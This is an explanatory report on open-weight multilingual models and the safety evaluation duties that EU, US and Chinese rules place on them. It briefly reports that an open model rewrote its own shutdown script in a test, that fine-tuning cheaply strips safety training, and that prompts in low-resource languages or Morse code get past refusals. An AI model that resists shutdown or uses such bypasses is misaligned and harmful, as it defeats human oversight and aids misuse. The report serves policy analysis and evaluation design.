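# Open-weight multilingual language models and safety evaluation requirements

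## What open-weight multilingual models are and what a safety evaluation measures

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers, or trillions in the largest models, that training adjusts to make the predictions more accurate. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API). Many open-weight models work in dozens of languages, and at least one was trained on text in more than a thousand, but most safety testing is in English.

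A safety evaluation is a set of tests meant to measure how often a model gives harmful answers, or how much harm someone could do with it. Laws and companies' own policies increasingly call for one before a release. The tests are harder to specify for a model that people can download, because what they run can differ greatly from what the testers checked.

### Weights and degrees of openness

Most downloadable models are not fully open source, although people often call them that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a scale that runs from models only their developer can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone can download and use without restriction. DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4, which have downloadable weights, fall between these extremes.

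A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developer also publishes the training data, code and methods. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, places OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, roughly in this group, and lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi as weights-only releases. Few prominent models are fully open. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

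An evaluator with only a model's weights can test how it answers in Swahili, but needs the training data to find out whether the developers trained it on any Swahili examples of refusing dangerous requests.

### One request, served and downloaded

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in Swahili for working code to break into a hospital's network. On the developer's own website, several safeguards can apply. The host may have checked who the customer is. If a filter detects the topic, it blocks the message before it reaches the model. If the message gets through, the model's response depends partly on its safety training, which teaches it to decline or handle harmful requests and whose effect is part of the weights. A second filter can check the answer. The host can also keep logs, so staff may notice a run of such requests and close the account. If the model turns out to have a general weakness,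 the host can patch it or take it offline.

Guardrails are the filters and monitors that a model's host runs around it. A served model is the model with these guardrails, as customers reach it through the host's website or API. Bare weights are the downloaded model run as published, without the host's guardrails.

Now the same person downloads the weights and runs them on rented hardware. Nobody checks their identity, no filter scans the Swahili message and no host keeps a log. The only safeguard left is the model's safety training. If the model refuses, the user can reword the request as often as they like, or make a modified copy by training the model further or altering it in some other way. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 US government report on open weights, cites an experiment that stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping the model's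 performance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Further training on ordinary, harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. However, they add that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that misuse by retraining is mostly a concern with well-resourced actors.

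| Protection | Served model | Bare weights | Modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and enforced usage rules | Available to the host | Gone | Gone |
| Input and output filters | Run by the host | Gone, unless the user adds some | Gone, unless the user adds some |
| Monitoring for misuse | Available to the host | Gone | Gone |
| Safety training | Present | Present | Possibly weakened or gone |
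| Fixes and withdrawal | Effective for all users at once | Effective only for users who choose to update | Effective only for users who choose to update |

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. The model did so at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test covered one model and one behavior, which is quite different from responding to a request for hacking code. Still, the 12% figure alone would be a poor guide to the downloadable model, which comes without the provider's guardrails. Under its risk policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its weight releases as different channels, and tests candidates for open release without the service's guardrails, as 刘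 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

### What the tests measure

A harmful-output test is the simpler kind. Testers send a model a list of harmful requests, and a person or an automated judge (a language model used as a grader) marks each answer. The harmful-output rate is the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer:

harmful-output rate = harmful answers ÷ prompts sent

If 30 of 1,000 English prompts draw harmful answers, the rate is 3%. If the same prompts in Swahili draw 110, the rate is 11%, and the language gap, which is the difference between English and another language on matched prompts, is 8 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

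A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do in a hazardous field such as cyberattacks or biology, whether or not it would normally refuse. Because refusals obstruct this measurement, testers try to bypass them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise distinguishes a system's capabilities from its propensity to use them, and says the science of measuring either is at an early stage.

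A model's capability and its tendency to refuse harmful requests can vary independently. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks it was given. Another model could refuse every task and be just as capable. Refusals are a valuable safeguard in a closed model, but they do less to stop a determined attacker with an open-weight model, who can train them away. They still protect the many people who will run the model unmodified.

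A low harmful-output rate is harder to interpret in a language the model handles badly, because a model that can barely form a sentence will seldom give usable instructions for anything. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that unstable text generation in such languages often confuses safety results with grammatical failure. The low rate may mean only that the model is incompetent in the language, and a later version that has learned it better could produce more harmful output.

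Testers can make either kind of measurement with a fixed benchmark or by red-teaming. A benchmark gives every model the same standard set of tasks, so it takes few resources to run and its results are easy to compare. In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully, changing tactics as they learn. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relays advice to run a quick benchmark first, then use expert red-teaming if the score suggests that a model has high dual-use potential.

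A benchmark misses failures its designers didn't anticipate. In an example from the 2025 Singapore document, researchers discovered only after release that a system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Red-teaming has a better chance of finding such failures, but a red team that finds nothing may have lacked time or access. Finding harmful text is also only a partial result. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes most exercises for stopping once the text appears, without testing whether a user could act on it or could have got as far with an ordinary web search.

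### One set of weights, many languages

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers combine text in many languages, split it into short fragments from a shared vocabulary, and train a single set of weights to predict it. Because the languages share weights, some of what the model learns in one carries over to the others, and it can often hold a conversation in a language without having seen a sample conversation in it. The second stage, post-training, includes most of the safety training and uses a much smaller collection of example answers and preferences to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

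A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training and testing. It can still have many speakers. Hausa, for example, has tens of millions but little text online. The shortage gets worse in later stages of training. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model with 1,811 languages in its pretraining data and 149, about 8% as many, in post-training. Some of those 149 may have no safety examples.

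Safety data is scarce outside English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. Safety in other languages therefore depends heavily on whether refusals learned in English carry over the way grammar and facts do. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to the internal patterns associated with safety in English. This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges, but it fits older findings that translating a harmful prompt into an underrepresented language can get it past safeguards designed mainly for English.

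Because the weights are open, speakers of a neglected language can partly remedy the neglect by training the model further themselves, without waiting for the developer. But this training can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### From BLOOM to Kimi

Open multilingual models began as research projects about access. The BigScience collaboration released BLOOM in 2022, making its weights, data and code available with some restrictions on use. Aya followed in 2024. Hernández-Cano and colleagues name both as exceptions to the usual practice of training on one language or a few well-resourced ones, and put their language coverage at roughly a tenth of Apertus's.

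The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. It is fully open and comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. About 40% of its training data is in languages other than English. EPFL's *Apertus* mentions Swiss German and Romansh among the languages that earlier models had neglected. The developers designed the data collection around legal compliance, which is separate from how the model behaves.

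The best-known open-weight releases of 2026 have been commercial models, promoted more for their capability than for their language coverage. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). It published the weights of the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Mistral, a French company, has been publishing weights since 2023.

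These models are not far behind the closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a common index and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A level of general ability that first went on sale at the start of September was free to download 64 days later.

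How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months overall since January 2026, but six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October. *How far behind are open models?*, another 2026 analysis, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. This difference suggests that public benchmarks slightly overstate how closely open models match closed ones. The lag in late 2026 is probably at least three months, and all of these figures exclude anything the closed laboratories have not released.

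### A revisable judgment and a permanent act

An evaluation usually supports a decision that can be reversed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and could not withdraw in the same way. Hosting sites can delete a model's page, which stops casual users from downloading it, but the copies that people have already made stay in circulation.

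Evaluations are fallible. The host of a served model can correct for this as evidence comes in, but once weights are published, new evidence can inform only warnings and later models, not change the copies already released. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set the capability levels that trigger concern more conservatively for open releases. How much more conservatively seems to me to depend on what the model can do. The release of a small translation model with no hazardous skills is just as irreversible, but few people need to worry about it.

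Arguments about openness and evaluation tend to run three questions together.

A provider is the person or body that develops a model and puts it on the market or publishes it. Whether openness legally exempts a provider from evaluating its model depends on the jurisdiction. It can also depend on categories such as systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. An exemption removes the legal duty to evaluate the model but does not change how safe the model is.

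Published weights let outsiders run tests that an API would not allow. NTIA considers access to weights necessary for most useful testing, but insufficient for the most exhaustive kind. Openness does not replace evaluation, because someone still has to test the model in the relevant languages, and outsiders who start on release day will report their findings when the developer can no longer recall the weights.

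An open model can pass a safety evaluation if the evaluation fits what is released. A pass for the served model depends on guardrails that the download lacks, while a pass for the bare weights covers only people who run them unchanged. To assess the worst case, testers have to try malicious fine-tuning themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such testing as uncommon in practice, with no settled method for doing it rigorously. OpenAI tried it on its gpt-oss models and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. That result is the basis for a safety claim, which is a statement about a model's safety together with the evidence and conditions on which it rests. The conditions here include how hard OpenAI's testers tried and which languages they used.

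## Working out which evaluation rules apply to an open release

Under the EU AI Act, releasing a model openly can exempt its provider from some documentation duties, but not from evaluating a model that carries systemic risk. Many open releases do not carry systemic risk, and the Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not separately require safety evaluations for such models, whether open or closed. A provider must therefore determine whether its model is general-purpose, whether the release meets the open-source conditions, and whether the model carries systemic risk.

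The main guide to these decisions is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on this document, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The guidelines predate the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes amendments that mostly postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems and add new prohibitions. Mayer Brown also dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's document. This is probably a mistake, but anyone relying on the thresholds below should check for a newer version.

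### Whether the Act covers the model

As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation, so most well-known open multilingual chat models easily qualify.

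There are exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it does only one narrow task. A dedicated translation model would plausibly not count as general-purpose for the same reason, however many languages it handles, though the Commission doesn't give that example. A smaller model can count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

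The duties begin when a provider places the model on the EU market. Uploading weights to a public repository can count, even if the download is free. In that case, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository. For a research consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. The Act limits "making available" to supply in the course of a commercial activity, so it is unclear whether some academic releases count. The Commission wants each case judged on its facts.

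The EU's duties for model providers apply wherever the developer is based. However, a developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider by clearly and unequivocally excluding use of the model on the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on those duties.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline would apply to BLOOM but not to Apertus, which is newer.

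### What the open-source exemption requires and removes

To use the exemption in Article 53(2), a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information about its architecture and how to use it. The provider need not publish the training data or code, so an open-weight model can qualify without being fully open.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Plenty of licences that people loosely call open fail this test. A provider loses the exemption if it:

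- limits use to research or non-commercial purposes
- forbids redistribution
- demands a separate licence once a product passes a certain number of users
- requires a commercial licence for particular uses

A provider may require credit and require that altered versions carry the same terms. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. It may verify who is downloading the model, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

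The provider can't charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. Making the model free for academic use but paid for commercial use counts as charging. So does hosting it exclusively on the provider's own site, if users must pay or see paid advertisements. Collecting personal data as a condition of access usually counts too, unless the provider uses the data only for security. Offering optional paid support or a premium version alongside a free, usable download does not count. A company that publishes its weights and also sells access through an API therefore seems to meet this condition.

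A provider that meets all these conditions no longer has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the testing process and evaluation results
- prepare documentation for companies that build on the model
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere

The provider of an open release must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces text that applies the same exemption to the Code's documentation measures.

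For a model without systemic risk, the exemption removes only a duty to document testing, since there was no separate duty to test. The Commission justifies the exemption by the transparency of open releases, although the weights alone don't show whether or how the developer tested the model in Hausa, for example. The required usage information must at least cover the model's capabilities and limitations. A provider that knows its model refuses harmful requests less reliably in some languages would have good reason to mention it there, but the Commission doesn't state this explicitly.

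### Systemic risk and the compute count

The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk. Article 51 places a model in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

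For many language models a short formula gives a usable estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a text fragment that the model learns to predict. The factor of six is about the number of operations per parameter needed to process one token and adjust the weights.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

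That is 63% of the threshold. The developer would have to train on about 23.8 trillion tokens to reach it.

Now take a model with 60 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (60 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is over the line, and an open licence no longer exempts its provider.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters, called active parameters, process any given token. The Commission offers the formula for "some dense" models, in which all parameters process every token, and it defines the parameter count as the total. Using active parameters goes beyond that wording, but it fits the Commission's more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. If the second model had 600 billion parameters in total, using that figure in the formula would give 1.44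 × 10^26, which is ten times too high.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. Even with an error that large, the first model would still be below the threshold, at 8.2 × 10^24, and the second would still be just above it, at 1.01 × 10^25.

Omitting compute from the cumulative count is a bigger source of error. The count includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, even samples the developer discarded. If the developer started from existing weights, the compute used to produce them also counts. The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model has 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP left for everything besides the main training run, and a long post-training phase could use a large part of that.

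Compute spent on evaluations and red-teaming doesn't count toward the threshold, so more testing never pushes a model over it. When a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the parent doesn't count toward the smaller model's total either. I think this is the weakest part of the test, because a distilled model can gain a lot of ability from its parent. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is the obvious remedy.

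Developers sometimes publish their hardware use but not their token count, in which case the estimate is the number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on H100 chips, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Outsiders can use this method to check whether a provider's position is plausible.

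Language plays no part in the calculation. A trillion tokens of Hausa count the same as a trillion tokens of English.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, so the notice may be due before training finishes. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. An open model well behind the leading closed ones might have a case, because the Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that moves over time. The duties continue while the Commission decides. Arguing that safety training or filters have dealt with the danger won't change the classification, though the provider can rely on them later as part of its risk mitigation.

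### What a provider must then evaluate

Article 55 adds four duties, which the European Commission summarises in its questions and answers. Providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties apply to open-source models too.

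The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code drawn up by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives the details. Signing the code is a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof. A provider that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate and may face more requests for information and model access.

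Signatories must complete a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market, with lighter tests at chosen points throughout its life. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, drawing on examples such as discrimination and illegal or hateful content. A provider who only counts how often a model refuses a list of harmful prompts would therefore have done a small part of the work, most of which requires dangerous-capability evaluations.

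The tests must be valid within the test setting, informative about behavior outside it, and reproducible. They must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed tasks. Testers must draw out what the model can do at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse it, and fine-tuning is one of the suggested techniques. To the extent that the provider relies on safeguards, testers must also check whether those safeguards survive jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and fine-tuning attacks. For an open release, these rules come close to requiring tests on modified copies, because a capable attacker can do more than write prompts.

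Samwald and colleagues give unusually concrete guidance on resources. Evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its internal workings. They suggest that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must also take part, unless the model qualifies for the "similarly safe or safer" route described below or the provider searches early and can't find anyone qualified.

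The provider puts all this into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning no longer hold. It also includes the results, how the testers got them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the provider is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. That delay is more serious for an open release, because people may have made thousands of copies of the model by then.

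Neither the Commission's guidelines nor the Safety and Security chapter requires testing in a particular language, but a provider could still find it hard to defend testing only in English. Signatories' evaluations have to match the expected context of use, and signatories have to show that the results are informative outside the test. If a company promotes a model for use in forty languages, English results alone are weak evidence about the other thirty-nine. This reading is an inference from general wording, and no court has ruled on it.

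### How the Code treats published weights

Signatories must choose safeguards that suit how they release the model and that withstand attacks, including fine-tuning. Suggested safeguards include withholding the weights at first and filtering inputs and outputs, but a provider can't rely on filters in copies that other people run.

After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and publishing the weights is an accepted way to do this. But evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards. The published model usually includes safety training, so a provider that has a version without it would still need to arrange access to that version or publish it, which would be much riskier.

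The provider's duty to protect the weights from theft ends when it publishes them. A model is also exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download. As open models improve, this exemption covers more closed ones. The exemption does not affect the duty to evaluate.

If the risks prove unacceptable, signatories must take steps that can include withdrawing or recalling the model. Neither step can undo an open release, so controlling the risks depends almost entirely on the assessment before release.

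### The "similarly safe or safer" route

A provider doesn't have to repeat the most demanding parts of the process for every model. It can compare a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment, including a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

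The new model then qualifies if it meets three conditions. First, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about. Second, the model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Third, nothing known about the model's design, behavior or safeguards must materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly report updates. The provider still has to run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

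This could save a lot of effort for a developer who publishes a series of similar open models. It is harder to use for the first open release of a model previously available only through an API. The weights and benchmark scores may be identical, but the download comes without the host's guardrails. This known difference in safeguards could well increase the risk of cyber or biological misuse.

The choice of benchmark matters for multilingual models as well. If a new version is no better than the reference in English but much better in Vietnamese, English benchmarks would miss the improvement and any added risk in Vietnamese. Samwald and colleagues require "relevant" benchmarks but don't say whether relevance depends on language.

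### When someone who fine-tunes becomes a provider

People who download a model and train it further usually take on none of these duties. According to the Commission, they become the provider of the modified model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

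For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third of the training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a university in Nigeria trains the model further on 10 billion tokens of Hausa. By the same formula, that takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is one five-hundredth of the threshold for becoming a provider. The university would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

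A modifier that exceeds the limit with an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties, including notification and evaluation. A large modification can also turn an ordinary model into one with systemic risk. Adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP to the 70-billion-parameter model would bring the cumulative total to 1.03 × 10^25, because the total includes the compute used to train the original weights.

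The rule suits the Hausa project, which would probably never happen if the university had to act as a regulated provider, but it works badly when someone removes a model's safety training. The retraining that did this to a Llama model used a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the indicator would not cover it, even though the resulting model may pose a very different risk, which is the Commission's stated concern. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion today and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

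For most modified copies, these rules don't specifically require anyone to evaluate the copy itself. The nearest substitute is the original provider's duty to test how well safeguards withstand fine-tuning, which applies only to models with systemic risk. But when the original provider trains the model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue.

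### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict market access (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

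The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not disclose who received them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

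A Commission spokesman, asked on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November.

Press coverage of these steps concentrates on closed models and doesn't name any open-weight provider as a target. Requests went to dozens of recipients, so some open-weight providers may well be among them. But there is no public example yet of the Commission questioning an open-source exemption, disputing an open model's compute figure or trying to recall published weights.

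Much also depends on what providers report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Verification should be somewhat easier for open models, because the AI Office can download the weights and rerun the tests, but it can't work out the training compute from the weights alone. Companies that build on a model can also help by complaining to the AI Office if they think its provider has broken the rules.

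### United States: published plans and a higher threshold

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The second example model, trained with 1.44 × 10^25 operations, would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside SB 53.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits an open release. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results of their assessments for each new model, including how far outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek up to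 $1 million per violation.

The law largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer. On language, it requires only that the transparency report list the languages the model supports. A developer could list fifty languages after testing for catastrophic risk in just one. Readers can still compare the list with the published assessments and ask about any languages the assessments don't cover.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither law specifies which languages to test in.

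Federal review of new models is voluntary and reportedly excludes US open-weight models. If so, an American company that publishes weights can't count on it to catch problems its own testers missed.

### China: rules for services offered to the public

Chinese rules apply mainly to AI services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Running a public chatbot on open weights is therefore covered, whether the operator is the original developer or another company, but uploading the weights alone is not clearly covered. Services capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

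A technical standard sets unusually exact thresholds for that assessment. The February 2024 version, which preceded the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, including threats to state security, discrimination and privacy violations. Testers draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs a set of questions the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95%, and a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, of which it may refuse no more than 5%.

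Nothing in the EU or American rules is as easy to check. But the results measure the service, including any filters around the model, so they are weak evidence about the bare weights. The 2024 text calls for varied sources of training data in each language but doesn't specify which languages the test questions must cover, so a service could presumably pass in Chinese alone.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 raise the separate issue of whether a technology may leave the country. They impose no duties until the government adopts them. A Chinese developer planning a worldwide release should check whether the final text covers model weights.

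### Who must evaluate what, and when

| Who | What they must do | When | Test languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: provider of an open model that meets the exemption, without systemic risk | No separate duty to evaluate; copyright policy and training summary still required | Since 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | None named |
| EU: provider of any other general-purpose model without systemic risk | Document the testing process and evaluation results | Same dates; keep up to date | None named |
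| EU: provider of a model with systemic risk, open or closed | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks | Throughout the model's life; under the Code, a full assessment before release | None named |
| EU: modifier using a third of the original compute or less | Normally no duties as a model provider | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU: modifier using more than a third | Document the changes; evaluate as well if the modified model carries systemic risk | On becoming the provider | None named |
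| California: large developer above 10^26 operations | Assess catastrophic risks under its own published framework and summarise the results | By deployment, since 1 January 2026 | None named, but must list supported languages |
| New York: large developer above 10^26 operations | Broadly the same as in California | From 1 January 2027 | None named |
| US federal government | Voluntary review, reportedly without US open-weight models | No fixed duty | No binding rule |
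| China: operator of a public service able to influence opinion | Security assessment, with test questions and pass rates set by the standard | Before offering the service | None specified for the test questions |

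## Whether publishing the weights can stand in for an evaluation

Publishing a model's weights helps outsiders test it, but it can't replace an evaluation. The opposite view still deserves a careful answer, because parts of it are true and because the EU's open-source exemption rests on a similar appeal to transparency. The argument goes like this:

1. Published weights let anyone test the model.
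2. Many people will test it.
3. Their findings will be better than the provider's, and more independent.
4. Those findings will lead to corrections.
5. Publishing the weights therefore does the job of an evaluation.

More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter argues that a broad community can examine open models, find their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It uses this argument to oppose bans and premature restrictions on open weights, but doesn't propose dropping evaluations.

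EU lawmakers wrote in a recital to the AI Act that transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from its obligations under the Act. Castro reproduces the recital in *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*.

### Who tests a published model

It is mostly true that anyone can test a published model, in any language and in ways a host might not allow. If the model is fully open, they can also search the training data. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages partly for this reason, as its spokesman told Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

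Hardware is the main obstacle to outside testing. *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative's public information page for its model, gives a launch command that spreads the 70-billion-parameter version over four graphics processors. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters. Outsiders can rent machines, so the hardware requirements limit who can test these models but don't rule out outside testing.

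It is less certain that many people will test a model for safety. Apertus has passed four million downloads, and its community lead knows of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 derivative versions. But the companies Ibrahim interviewed mostly wanted to know whether the model was useful to them. Artificialy, in Ticino, tested translation and multilingual conversation. Liip, a Zurich agency, cared most about whether answers stuck to the available sources. A model could do well on these criteria and still help with fraud when asked in Hausa.

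No one is required to test models in the less-studied languages. Companies test the languages their customers use, and researchers often use existing benchmarks, which are mostly in English. Open weights let speakers of a neglected language start testing without the provider's help, and defenders of open release can argue that these speakers have the best reason to do it. That is a good reason to publish weights, but the speakers may not have the time, money or training. Someone can organise the testing, as the participants in a Singapore-led joint exercise did, but then it comes from a planned evaluation.

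### What outsiders find, and when

Outsiders are often more independent than the provider and more willing to criticize its work. On 5 August 2026, three weeks after the release of Apertus 1.5, AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the public summary of the model's training data a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The developers had said they used web crawlers but hadn't explained how. Still, the lab was grading a document, which takes much less work than testing a model's behavior in dozens of languages.

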